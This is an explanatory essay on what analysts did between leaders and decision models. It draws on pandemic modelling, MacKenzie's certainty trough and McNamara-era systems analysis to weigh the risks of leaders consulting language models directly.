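# The loss of expert intermediaries between leaders and their decision models

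## What did analysts do between a leader and a model?

Political and military leaders use computer models to estimate what a decision will lead to, such as how many hospital beds an epidemic will fill or how much protection a weapon provides for its cost. For most of these models' history, an analyst chose the model, ran it and gave the leader the result, with some account of how far to believe it. A leader can now put the same question to a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions on almost any subject in ordinary language. Some office-holders already do this and read the answer without an analyst.

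In the older arrangement, the analyst was an intermediary, a person who runs or interprets a model for a leader and can say what the model leaves out. Disintermediation is when a leader uses a model without such a person. Whether this matters depends on what the intermediary did and how much of that work the leader or the language model can take over.

### Specialised models and language models

A decision model is a formal representation, usually a computer program, that turns stated assumptions into results that inform a choice. A model that serves one question well can be useless for a closely related one. Edward Quade (1981) illustrated this in *Predicting the Consequences* by comparing a model to the rough map that someone sketches for a passing motorist. The map shows turnings but not restaurants, so a motorist who wants lunch on the way needs a different one. Quade had written for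 years at RAND, the American research institute that developed systems analysis (the comparison of policy or weapons options by cost and effect).

An epidemic model takes in figures such as how many people each patient infects and produces a curve of cases over time. It does not show how closing schools affects the economy. *Chapter 5* (2023), the modelling chapter of an official British report on Covid-19, states that infectious disease modelling cannot balance illness against economic and social harm. This narrow scope lets a critic read the assumptions, change one and run the program again. But running it takes a specialist, and that requirement alone used to put a person between the leader and the result.

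A language model needs no such operator and has no such visible limit. It answers questions about epidemics, tariffs and artillery alike, and its assumptions are not listed as parameters that someone could inspect. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guide to analysis, classes most AI models as "black boxes" for this reason. It also warns that people are more likely to use a model outside its intended scope when it serves many purposes, and a language model serves a great many. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that this breadth can create an illusion of universal competence, because the prose is just as fluent when the answer is wrong.

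The two kinds of model can also work together. A language model with the right tools can write a small epidemic model, run it and report the result. The leader may never look at this decision model.

### The intermediary's six tasks

Intermediaries often work in groups. The Government Analysis Function separates the analyst, who does the work, from an "assurer", who checks it and must be independent, and an "approver", who signs it off. Between them they have six tasks.

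Analysts first turned a leader's worry, such as "Are we going to be all right?", into a question that a model could answer. During the pandemic, this was the job of the secretariat of SPI-M-O, the committee of epidemic modellers that advised the British government. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021) describes how the secretariat's scientists turned each policy "ask" into something the modellers could work on, then translated the results back. Officials at first asked the modellers to predict the future, as *Chapter 5* recounts, and only later learned to ask what would follow from a given policy. The modellers needed the government's help too. Graham Medley, who chaired the group, complained in evidence reported by openDemocracy that the government would not share the policies it was considering, and that "we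 cannot make a policy-neutral model". According to its summary, RAND's *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) had already stressed that the question, not the model, is important.

The analyst next chooses a model. A formula may be enough if the relations are simple. If chance matters, as in traffic, the analyst may need a simulation that runs the same situation many times. If the outcome depends on how an opponent reacts, the analyst may need a game with human players. Analysts can also use more than one model. SPI-M-O's practice was to get at least two independent analyses of each policy question, partly to expose errors that one team would miss.

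The analyst then checks the data for outliers and outdated figures, and considers whether numbers from one place apply in another. When the Omicron variant appeared in South Africa in late 2021, it seemed milder, but British modellers could not tell whether it would also be milder in Britain, because the two populations differed in age and in their history of infection and vaccination.

The fourth task is sensitivity analysis, which means rerunning a model with changed assumptions to see how far the result moves. This can be more useful than the headline figure. According to *Chapter 5*, the most complex British pandemic models were most useful for finding which variables the outcome depended on.

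The analyst then states the limits of the result. The British guide requires this, saying the analyst "shall" describe any limitations. It says only that the leader, or whoever commissioned the work, "should" understand and apply them, and it defines "should" as advice that people follow or explain why they didn't. So even under the guide's rules, the analyst can do the job perfectly and the warning can still have no effect.

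Last, the intermediary sometimes has to decline to answer because no available model fits. Written guidance covers this less fully. The British guide tells analysts to discuss at the outset whether a black-box model suits the problem and, if they cannot reduce a high risk of error, to consider terminating or transferring that risk. In practice, analysts often refuse only part of a request, such as the exact date on which an epidemic will peak.

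All this describes how practitioners think the job should be done. Quade (1966), in *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis*, listed the analyst's bias among the typical pitfalls. A chain of intermediaries can also lose caveats as well as add them. The French modeller Simon Cauchemez told the workshop behind *Redefining pandemic preparedness* that detail was sometimes lost between modellers and policy-makers.

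### Where the tasks go when a leader asks directly

| Task | With a direct query to a language model |
|---|---|
| Turn the worry into a question | Left to the leader, whose wording sets the question; the language model fills any gaps |
| Choose the model | Handed to the language model, usually out of the leader's sight |
| Check the data | Handed to the language model, which may lack local knowledge of how officials gathered the figures |
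| Run variants | Skipped unless the leader asks or the language model offers |
| State limits | Handed to the language model; the leader must judge whether they are the right ones |
| Decline to answer | Handed to the language model, which seldom does so |

The independent check by a second person drops out altogether, unless the leader arranges one.

The first row of the table probably matters most, and there is recent evidence on it. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied cases where three junior researchers read an answer from an AI research agent, a language model that searches for sources and writes a cited report, and then reworded their question. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information missing from the first, most often the scope (which period, place or population) or the precise technical term. The team then removed such details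 from several hundred test questions and gave both versions to three agents. Without the scope or the right term, the answers generally met the original need less well, but the citations supported the claims about as well as before, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. The agents most often answered without flagging the missing detail, and when they did flag it, they usually stated an assumption and continued.

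Wen and colleagues did not test the closed commercial research systems, which may behave differently. The researchers in their study also fixed their own questions after seeing a poor answer, and a leader can do the same in minutes. But that requires recognising that the answer is poor, which is harder for a minister reading about epidemics than for a junior researcher reading in their own field.

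Language models can often recognize an ambiguous question, but they rarely ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models a set of questions, more than half of them ambiguous. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60–80% of the time, though they also flagged many clear questions. When simply given the question, they nearly always answered it, and even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. These were older systems, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, but the agents in the newer study by Wen and colleagues, one of them running on GPT-5.4, show much the same habit.

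Language models are also weak at declining to answer, for a related reason. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) tested them on questions that have no answer, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. The models often answered anyway, even though their internal activity distinguished the impossible questions from the possible ones before they produced a word. That signal had almost no overlap with the one behind their refusals of harmful requests. Training had given them a way to refuse dangerous requests but had not connected it to unanswerable questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) surveys earlier work that found the same reluctance to decline across model sizes and families. Policy questions are harder than an undefined cotangent, because a question that no decision model fits rarely looks impossible. Human analysts do not always decline such questions either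 when a minister is impatient for an answer.

### An example with hospital beds

Suppose a country's hospitals will run out of beds once cases reach sixteen times today's number. That is four doublings, so the beds will fill in four times the doubling time. The best estimate of the doubling time is five days, which gives 20 days. But the country has case counts for only a short period, and they fit any doubling time from four to seven days, so the beds could fill in anywhere from 16 to 28 days.

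Now suppose an emergency ward takes 18 days to open. A leader who hears "20 days" sees two days to spare and may wait for the next cabinet meeting. If the analyst instead says "16 to 28 days, because we have too few case counts to pin down the growth rate," the leader sees that the ward could open two days late even if ordered this morning. The cause is as useful as the range because it shows the leader which number to watch. In four days, cases will have doubled if the doubling time is four days, but risen by only about half if it is seven.

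A language model can give the second answer as easily as the first. It may offer the range unprompted, and it will very likely give it to a leader who asks how firm the 20 days are and what would change them. The arithmetic is easy, but the knowledge behind the four and the seven is harder to replace. An analyst in the health ministry took them from the country's own counts and may know that half the clinics report late. The language model has only what the leader typed in and what it can find, which might be a doubling time from another country's outbreak.

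The analyst's range can also be wrong. On 16 March 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, citing his scientific advisers, said that cases could double every five or six days. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues report that later analysis found a doubling time of three days. At that pace, even doubling the number of hospital beds overnight would delay their filling by only three days. A modeller's witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) gave a retrospective figure of 3.7 to 4.2 days, so the experts still disagreed. In the invented country, the beds would fill in 20 to 24 days on Johnson's figures, about 15 to 17 on the witness's, and 12 on the three-day estimate, which is outside the careful analyst's range. A range's usefulness depends on its calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statement proves right. About nine in ten of the ranges an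 analyst gives with 90% confidence should contain the true figure.

### Over-trust and the two claims

Over-trust means relying on a model more than its accuracy on the question at hand warrants, and unwarranted distrust means relying on it less. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, drew the same contrast for machines in general, but they treated trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour that may follow from it. For a leader's decisions, the behaviour is what matters. A president may profess deep scepticism about a forecast and still plan around it because nothing else is available.

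Experimenters often use a simpler test, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out. It defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The test works for counting errors across many trials but less well for judging a single decision, because a leader who follows a source that is right 95% of the time will sometimes accept bad advice without having trusted the source too much.

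In the invented country, a leader trusts the model too much if they treat day 20 as a fixed date, and too little if they dismiss "16 to 28 days" as guesswork and ignore the finding that the beds will probably fill within a month. Intermediaries can cause the second mistake by adding too many caveats to a sound result. More restraint is therefore not always better, and a leader who gets a clear answer directly from a good model may sometimes trust it the right amount for the first time.

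The worry about disintermediation combines two claims that need separate evidence:

- Analysts restrained leaders' over-trust in models.
- Direct access to a language model removes that restraint.

Analysts restrained leaders' trust in models only if they voiced their doubts and leaders then relied less on weak results. One reason to expect such doubts is the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough", a pattern in which doubt is lowest among people who are committed to a technology but do not produce the knowledge about it. On that view, analysts could supply doubt that leaders lacked. If analysts mostly passed on false confidence, or leaders ignored them, losing the analysts removes little restraint, though a language model's fluent answers could still create over-trust.

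The claim about direct access could be wrong even if analysts did restrain their leaders. The language model's output might explain the limits just as well as an analyst would, or the leader's staff might check the answer before anyone acts on it. The cleanest test would be to give comparable leaders the same model output, some with an intermediary and some without, and compare how closely their reliance on the model matched its accuracy.

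## Does confidence in a technology depend on how close people are to it?

MacKenzie developed the idea of the certainty trough while studying nuclear missiles. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, he traced how American engineers, officers and politicians came to believe, or refused to believe, that a warhead could cross the Arctic and land close enough to a Soviet missile silo to destroy it. He returned to the pattern in a chapter, *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998), where he called it an oversimplification to assume that the people closest to a technology have the most confidence in it and that people who know nothing about it are afraid of it.

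The pattern gives reason to worry about disintermediation only on certain conditions, and some later evidence goes against it.

### The curve and its three groups

MacKenzie drew the pattern as a line on a graph. The horizontal axis is a person's distance from the work that produces knowledge about the technology, such as testing it. The vertical axis is how uncertain that person is about what the technology can do. From left to right, the line starts fairly high, falls into a trough and then climbs to its highest point.

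The people who produce the knowledge are at the left. For missiles, these were the engineers who ran test flights and worked out accuracy figures from them. They had some doubt about the figures because they knew how much judgement went into them.

Doubt is lowest among people who are committed to the technology but only use knowledge that others produce, such as programme managers and the officers who planned strikes. They hear the accuracy figure in a briefing and never see the test logs. When people pass on a conclusion without the evidence behind it, the next person has little to question, which organisation theorists call "uncertainty absorption". The users' plans and budgets also depend on the figure, so they have little reason to look for problems with it.

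The people at the far right are alienated from the institution behind the technology or committed to a rival one. They may know no more about the tests than the users do, but they don't trust the people who vouch for the figure, and they often gain if it is wrong.

In the 1998 chapter, MacKenzie says that several pieces of research suggest the pattern and that he shows it "schematically." He did not plot measurements, so readers can't tell from the drawing how much less doubt a general has than an engineer, or how far from the test range the dip begins.

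### What people doubted about missile accuracy

For the book, MacKenzie interviewed people who had designed, tested and managed guidance systems. Much of their work concerned one number, the circular error probable, which is the radius of the circle within which half the warheads should land.

An error in a missile's circular error probable, C, can greatly change how many silos an attack is expected to destroy. Suppose a warhead destroys any silo within a distance R of where it lands, and the misses follow a bell curve around the target. The chance that one warhead destroys the silo is then 1 − 0.5^k, where k is (R/C)². For a hypothetical missile with R at 300 metres and C at 200 metres, k is 2.25 and the chance is 79%. If C is really 300 metres, k is 1 and the chance is 50%. A general who relied on the 200-metre figure and fired one warhead at each of 100 silos would expect to destroy about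 79 but would destroy about 50.

Engineers could not measure C, the accuracy figure, under wartime conditions. The United States tested its land-based long-range missiles mainly by firing them from California towards Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. Small variations in gravity along the route push a missile off course if its guidance system doesn't allow for them, and flights across the Pacific could not reveal such errors on the polar route. The Air Force also moved missiles to California and prepared them for each test, which it could not have done in a war. So engineers had to use these tests to infer how accurate the missiles would be in a war that nobody had fought, and they could think the inference reasonable and still be unsure of it.

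Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, had long been sceptical of missiles and made their supposed accuracy a campaign issue. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a seminar group's notes on MacKenzie's work, describes him and other supporters of bomber spending as seeing far more uncertainty in the missiles than the people who worked on them did.

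Other people used the same doubt about accuracy to argue for cancelling the MX missile, guiding missiles by radio or building larger warheads, according to a list by MacKenzie quoted in *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006).

An objection in the seminar notes is that the horizontal axis therefore mixes closeness to the work with politics, such as which armed service a person belongs to or whether they are running for office. Goldwater, for example, was a general in the Air Force Reserve, so he was closer to the missiles than most voters were. His support for bombers explains his doubts about the missiles better than his distance from them does.

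MacKenzie later found clearer evidence that producers have doubts. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), he describes interviews that he and Graham Spinardi held with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Although bomb design was almost routine by then, the designers stressed that they relied on human judgement, rather than hard data or sure deduction from theory, to know how a weapon would behave. Many were uneasy that a ban on test explosions would make them rely much more on computer simulation. MacKenzie adds that they may have had particular reasons for stressing judgement. An obvious one is that doubt about simulation is an argument for more tests.

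### Collins on distance

MacKenzie's 1998 chapter cites earlier work by Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades among the physicists searching for gravitational waves. Collins's slogan is that in science, as in love, "distance lends enchantment". Collins and Pinch write in *The Golem at Large* that the more direct experience people have of a case, the less sure they often are about what is right.

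Collins and Pinch illustrate this with the Patriot, the missile that American forces used against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Early reports put its success rate at 100%. The figure then fell to 42 out of 45, then to 60% overall, and then to the 25% investigators felt confident of. By a Congressional hearing in April 1992, the count was one Scud destroyed in Saudi Arabia and perhaps one in Israel. The figures fell because government agencies looked more and more carefully. Collins and Pinch warn that the low figures include only kills that investigators could be confident of, so the Patriots may have destroyed more. The inquiries reduced certainty without establishing how many Scuds the Patriots had hit.

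The book covers only disputed cases, which Collins and Pinch say are unrepresentative because most science and technology is undisputed. A close look at a voltmeter doesn't make an engineer doubt voltmeters. Closeness produces doubt when something remains unsettled, as is common with decision models. Another chapter covers the economic models of the British government's advisers, which Collins and Pinch call useless for forecasting because the models' uncertainties were so large.

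Collins and MacKenzie seem to disagree about people far from the work. Collins expects certainty to grow with distance, while MacKenzie's graph shows doubt returning among those farthest away. But in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins says that from far away science looks more decisively perfect "or wrong". On this view, Goldwater was as certain as the missile's supporters, but of the opposite conclusion.

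This points to an ambiguity in MacKenzie's vertical axis. His line puts an engineer who is unsure whether the circular error probable is 200 metres or 300 high up, along with a bomber advocate who is sure the missiles will fail. The engineer's doubt gives a leader a range to plan for, while the advocate offers a rival answer with just as much confidence.

The Patriot dispute also shows that people close to a technology do not always doubt it. In 1992 Raytheon, which made the Patriot, still claimed that the missile had shot down most of the Scuds.

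### Lahsen's study of climate modellers

*Seductive Simulations?* (2005), by the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, challenged MacKenzie's account of the producers. Lahsen studied the scientists who build general circulation models, the large computer simulations that researchers use to project climate change. She used participant observation, spending long periods among the people she studied, and interviewed modellers and the atmospheric scientists who dealt with them, including some at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado.

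Some of the sharpest doubts came from people just outside the modelling teams, mostly meteorologists trained in weather observation who wanted to check the models against data. They complained of a "fortress mentality", and one said that the developers had built a shell that outside ideas could not enter. Lahsen took this to suggest that such users sometimes know of limitations that modellers are unwilling, and perhaps unable, to accept. *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on a climate sceptic's blog, quotes the relevant passages of her paper.

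*Trusting the Models* (2006), a blog post about her study, describes a small example of how this can happen. Two researchers had simulated the climate of Mexico's Yucatan region to see whether drought could have contributed to the collapse of the Classic Maya. They wrote that their figures "confirm" that the region has irregular but recurring rainfall shortages. The figures showed only that the model produces such shortages. Elsewhere in the paper, they discussed the model's shortcomings carefully, so people can know a model's faults and still slip into treating its output as an observation.

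Lahsen's study changes the curve in two ways. Doubt may be greatest a step away from the producers, among people who know enough to test the model but have not spent years building it, because producers are not always the best judges of their own model. She also found it hard to separate producers from users. Many teams contribute to a climate model, so a scientist who builds the ocean part may have to rely on other teams' work on clouds. That scientist would be at the left of the curve for oceans and perhaps in the dip for clouds.

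She claimed that modellers do not necessarily have a consistent "healthy skepticism", and she thought the same of people who use models and theories in general. She did not conclude that modellers are gullible, and in a reply to readers of *Trusting the Models* she worried that people could use her study for a "cheap shot" against them. Her own paper quotes a scientist who said that modellers get a bad name by publishing whatever their model produces and believing it.

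Modellers have defended the older view. In a comment under *Truth Machines*, the climate modeller Isaac Held wrote that some of his colleagues oversell their research, others are too critical of it, and most spend the bulk of their time comparing models with observations. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe goes further in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*, saying "The more you know about models, the less you trust them".

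But Held and Hayhoe were speaking for their own profession, and the meteorologists Lahsen quotes had a grievance, since they wanted more say in how modellers tested their work. It is unclear how common the fortress mentality was. One reader of *Trusting the Models* suggested competition as a safeguard, because modellers who might go easy on their own model are unlikely to do the same for a competitor's. This is a good argument for getting independent analyses, as the British pandemic committee did.

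### Evidence from computers and chatbots

In a study of accidental deaths involving computers, reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie found that overconfidence in computerised systems seemed to be a major factor, which suggests that low doubt among users can do harm. He also argued that software errors had killed so few people, despite being so common, because designers distrusted computers. They were slow to give computers control of anything dangerous, and they added mechanical locks and backup systems in case the software failed.

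The operators could trust the machine completely without hearing the designers' doubts, because the designers had built those doubts into the equipment. A leader who reads an estimate of hospital beds has no such protection. Doubts about the estimate have to reach the leader in words, or through staff who can delay the decision.

Few studies test the curve directly. The closest for language models is *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey and interview study of university students. Students with a limited or uncertain understanding of language models reported significantly more trust in ChatGPT than students who were more confident in their understanding. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week also trusted it more than those who used it less often.

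Both results fit the left half of the curve, where doubt falls as people move from producing knowledge to using it. One interviewee, a postgraduate in biomedical AI named Ishaan, resembled MacKenzie's insiders. He trusted ChatGPT to correct grammar but trusted it less with complex tasks involving references, and he attributed his caution to knowing how machine learning works.

Other details fit the curve less well. Computer science students reported marginally more trust than students in other fields, so technical training did not reliably make students more doubtful. Frequent use may also be a result of trust rather than its cause, since people who trust a tool have more reason to use it. No group in the study had built ChatGPT, so the study could not test the producers' end of the curve. It also measured self-reported trust and did not compare it with how often ChatGPT answered the students'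 questions correctly. Some experiments have found a similar non-linear pattern in automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

### Where leaders and analysts sit

A leader's place on the curve depends on what they have committed themselves to. A president who has paid for a missile and planned a strategy around it is in the trough, while a candidate who campaigns against the missile is at the far right of the curve.

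An analyst's doubts about a model also depend on how closely the analyst has worked with it. Suppose two people might brief a health minister on hospital beds. The first fitted the epidemic model to the country's case counts, reran it with other doubling times and saw the answer move from 16 days to 28, so this analyst has doubts to pass on. The second received a finished run from a university team and turned it into a page for the minister. This official may have the same job title but knows the result only as a user, and if the ministry has already adopted the model, the official is in the same trough of low uncertainty as the minister. Bypassing the second official would deprive the minister of little or no doubt, and it might even help, because there would be one less step at which caveats could be lost.

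Analysts who have doubts may also keep them to themselves. Loukissas summarises MacKenzie's argument that engineers and project managers benefit when people see technical facts as separate from politics, because this protects the technology from outside criticism. An engineer who told Congress that the accuracy figure was uncertain would have helped the bomber lobby. The interviews show that insiders admitted doubts to a sociologist, often long after the decisions, but not that they told a general or a president at the time.

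The curve shows how sure people are, but not who was right. Whether they trust a model too much also depends on how accurate it is. According to the notes *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"*, there was reasonable confidence after 1960 that the missiles could do their job. In that case, the officers in the trough may have trusted the missiles about as much as they should have, and the bomber advocates may have trusted them too little.

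MacKenzie's pattern therefore supports the worry about disintermediation only if the leader trusts the model too much. The analyst must have worked closely enough with the model to see it fail, but not be so attached to it that they won't admit the failures. The analyst's warning must also reach the leader and change how much the leader relies on the model.

### A leader who asks a chatbot

Nobody has placed leaders who use chatbots on MacKenzie's curve, so their position on it has to be inferred. A leader who asks a chatbot when the hospital beds will fill is far from how the answer is produced. The leader did not collect the case counts or choose the doubling time, and has not seen the language model's test results, which its developers know much better. A leader who also uses the chatbot every day and likes it fits the description of a committed user well.

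A leader who wrote the question, chose the follow-ups and watched the answer appear may feel more like a producer than a user. The language model may even have built a small epidemic model on request. This blurs the line between producer and user further than Lahsen's climate scientists did. The leader has commissioned a model and read its output within minutes, but has not done the work that makes producers doubtful, such as throwing out bad data or trying to work out why a run gave absurd results.

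Direct access could also move a leader towards the producers' end. With a chatbot, a minister can try a doubling time of four days, then seven, and see how the bed estimate changes, which provides some of the experience that makes analysts cautious. But the minister has to think of trying this, and a person in the trough has little reason to test the estimate.

A leader who dislikes AI or the companies that make it would be at the far right of the curve and might dismiss a sound estimate. A minister who used to be a doctor may catch a chatbot's mistakes about infection, much as Ishaan learned where not to trust ChatGPT. But a missile engineer's doubts concerned the same missile that the general planned to use, while a chatbot answers questions on many subjects. A finance minister who finds an error in its answers about government bonds may become more careful about bonds and still trust its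 answers about artillery.

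## How did systems analysts check the models used by US defence leaders?

MacKenzie's engineers admitted their doubts to a sociologist, often long after the decisions had been made. In 1961 the US Department of Defense set up a group of analysts to find the doubtful assumptions in weapons studies and show them to the Secretary of Defense before he decided. The group took its methods from RAND, where one of the first big systems analyses had gone badly.

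### Two bomber studies at RAND

The mathematician Edwin Paxson led that early study, which RAND finished in 1950, to determine which bomber the Air Force should buy for an atomic attack on the Soviet Union. Paxson's team compared hundreds of thousands of combinations of aircraft and bombs to find the one that would do the most damage for the money. The calculation favoured large numbers of cheap turboprop aircraft, many carrying no bomb and serving only to confuse Soviet defences. Air Force commanders wanted fast jets and rejected the study. One complaint was that it counted the cost of the aircraft but put no value on the lives of the crews.

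The commanders had a motive for finding fault, but the fault was real, and they saw it because they knew what flying such a mission involved. Here the leaders restrained the analysts' trust in a model, while people who worry about losing expert intermediaries assume that analysts do the restraining.

Albert Wohlstetter, who had trained as a logician, took on the smaller question of where the Air Force should base the bombers it planned to have between 1956 and 1961. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues set out a general way to think about bases and applied it to that force. A base near the Soviet Union shortened the flight to the target but put parked bombers within easy reach of a surprise attack. The team compared four arrangements and recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases only for refuelling. The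 Air Force accepted much of this advice.

Wohlstetter credited several other RAND studies in his acknowledgements, including two on air defence, so Paxson's failure was not the only source of his method. But Wohlstetter's study did avoid Paxson's mistakes. Paxson had searched an enormous number of designs for the best one on a single measure. Wohlstetter's team compared a few options and asked which would still work if the Soviet Union struck first. They also briefed Air Force officers repeatedly, which let the officers object while the analysts could still respond.

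Later systems analysts kept this approach. *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (2019), a post on the defence purchasing blog Acquisition Talk, quotes Clark Murdock, who wrote a book on defence policy. Murdock says systems analysis explores what follows from different assumptions and does not ordinarily try to compute the best solution.

### From RAND to the Pentagon

RAND's analysts had a lot of freedom but little influence over what happened to their work. Alain Enthoven, an economist at RAND from 1956 to 1960, explained in a mid-1980s interview, American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, that RAND could tell the Air Force that the Navy's Polaris missile submarine was a good weapon and that the Air Force should not fight it. But RAND gave this advice in confidence and did not talk to the press, the Army or the Navy. Enthoven recalled in *Oral History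 Transcript* (1968) that by 1959, studies he thought were good seemed to be ending up in the files with no action.

Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, wanted to read systems analysts' studies. He made Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department, his comptroller, and Hitch gave Alain Enthoven a leading part in the department's reforms. By 1965 Enthoven was an assistant secretary and ran the Office of Systems Analysis.

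Before 1961, Enthoven said, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) recommended forces without telling the Secretary what they would cost, and budget officials recommended totals without saying what forces the money would buy. Under McNamara, the analysts gave the Secretary several options, with forces and costs side by side. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* lists the options in such a comparison: the approved programme, the change a service preferred, the Joint Chiefs' recommendation and other possibilities. For each one, the analysts forecast the number of aircraft and the cost year by year.

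The options could differ widely in cost. In 1968 the Joint Chiefs agreed on forces that would have cost $110 billion, while the department had asked Congress for close to $80 billion the year before.

Some leaders did not want the extra information. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith described the office's work in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). Acquisition Talk's *If Congress doesn’t make multi-billion dollar weapon decisions, who should?* (2021) reproduces a passage about Senator Karl Mundt, who protested that Congress was "the wrong arena" for choosing between defence systems because its members were not defence experts, economists or engineers. Enthoven and Smith then discussed a small, expert staff that reported directly to the Secretary.

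### A dispute over missile defence

A dispute over missile defence illustrates the office's working rules. The Army wanted a system to shoot down Soviet missiles heading for American cities, and it had extensive material showing that the system would be very effective. McNamara asked Enthoven and the Secretary of the Army to go through both offices' calculations together. They had to settle any differences in arithmetic. Where they disagreed about an assumption, they had to write down each side's arguments and evidence and calculate how much the disagreement changed the result.

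Most of the disagreements turned out not to matter. For instance, the Army assumed "preferential defence", in which the defenders would sacrifice some cities at the last minute and concentrate on saving others. Enthoven saw serious practical problems with this. But when he and the Army Secretary ran the calculation with and without it, the result hardly changed, so they dropped the subject.

The Army had never written down the assumption that did matter. It had taken its figures for future Soviet missiles from the official national intelligence estimates, which looked like the safest source. But the intelligence agencies had assumed in those estimates that the United States would have no missile defence. If the United States built one, the Soviet Union could add decoys and multiple warheads, and Enthoven's calculations indicated that these would make the defence ineffective.

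The two men gave McNamara a table showing how well the system would work if the Soviet Union did nothing and if it reacted in various ways. Enthoven did not believe that any calculation could give a meaningful probability of a reaction, so they included none and left McNamara to judge how likely one was.

Enthoven thought McNamara first saw how important the Soviet reaction might be, after studying calculations that the office had run for him. The office then developed the point and pressed the Army on it. McNamara could not have sorted through the Army's material alone, but he was also unusually numerate and looked for the weak point himself.

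### The working rules

Enthoven wanted every study to be open to everyone interested, in a form that let them find hidden assumptions. His example was a 1961 Navy briefing on how many Polaris submarines to buy. The Navy worked back from the targets to the number of submarines and never mentioned the Air Force, which then had most of the country's strategic nuclear weapons. Enthoven had at first advised McNamara not to demand every study, because he feared the services would press their researchers to distort their studies, but McNamara demanded them anyway and told his staff to keep them honest.

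The same rule applied to data. Enthoven got his analysts security clearance for the basic intelligence so that they could examine it themselves. When they compared ground forces, the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, looked overwhelmingly stronger than NATO if they counted divisions, but the two sides were roughly equal if they counted soldiers, tanks and guns.

The analysts used **sensitivity analysis** when nobody knew the value of some quantity. They ran the calculation with a low figure, a high one and the one they thought most probable. If the answers differed widely, that was a reason to keep options open or buy insurance. As insurance against the Soviet force growing faster than predicted, McNamara approved an extra factory for Minuteman missiles. The department expected never to use the factory, but it was much cheaper than the missiles themselves.

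Analysts could grant the assumptions most favourable to a proposal and check whether it still failed, a method RAND analysts called *a fortiori* reasoning. Enthoven used it outside defence when coal producers and railroads wanted tighter limits on oil imports to create jobs in Appalachia. Although the cost per job depended on disputed assumptions about supply and demand, his team thought it could show that each job would cost electricity users at least $12,000 a year, and probably many times that. A leader could therefore reject the proposal without deciding which estimate was right.

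McNamara's staff drafted long memoranda to the president on each part of the military programme and sent the drafts out for criticism. The services and the Joint Chiefs replied in writing. Other departments also took part. A declassified paper held by the National Security Archive records a meeting where State Department officials discussed what comments to give McNamara on his memorandum about strategic forces.

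These exchanges mattered because the office had models of its own, and its analysts could grow attached to them. Quade warned of this bias in his writings on pitfalls. He also warned against neglecting the larger uncertainty about what an enemy will do while treating chance variation carefully. Sensitivity analysis helps only with the assumptions that the analyst thinks to vary, and critics with different interests are more likely to notice the others.

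James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later became Secretary of Defense, was more interested in the politics. In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, Schlesinger (1967) argued that systems analysis could sharpen a decision-maker's judgement but had general limitations. He also thought the Defense Department's structure had made the method relatively easy to introduce there, so its success was a poor guide to how it would do in more politicised civilian agencies. He returned to the subject in a 1968 memorandum for a Senate subcommittee, *Planning, programming, budgeting, uses and abuses of analysis*.

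Enthoven agreed that the rules had no authority of their own. He said the services would have bypassed the analysts and gone straight to McNamara if they had thought systems analysis was only his and Hitch's idea.

### How many warheads are enough?

Enthoven and Smith's most famous calculation was about how many nuclear weapons the United States needed to deter a Soviet attack. They assumed that the Soviet Union had struck first and asked what the surviving American weapons could destroy in return. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on their book gives the first two lines of the results. The 52 million in the second line and the differences in the third can be calculated from the note's percentages.

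| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | about 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| Added by the second 100 | about 15 million | 6 points | 13 points |

The second hundred warheads would kill fewer than half as many people as the first hundred and destroy less than a quarter as much industry. According to the note, the returns diminished sharply relative to the expense at higher numbers.

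The curve flattens because an attacker would aim the first warheads at the largest cities and later ones at smaller cities. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985), who plotted similar calculations made for McNamara in 1967, estimated that even a 100-kiloton warhead, a tenth of the size in the table, could destroy about 50 square kilometres, an area where about 100,000 people live in a typical large city. A small town has far fewer people to kill, however large the warhead. In the American Heritage interview, Enthoven called this a "flat-of-the-curve" argument, meaning that beyond some point no targets worth attacking remain.

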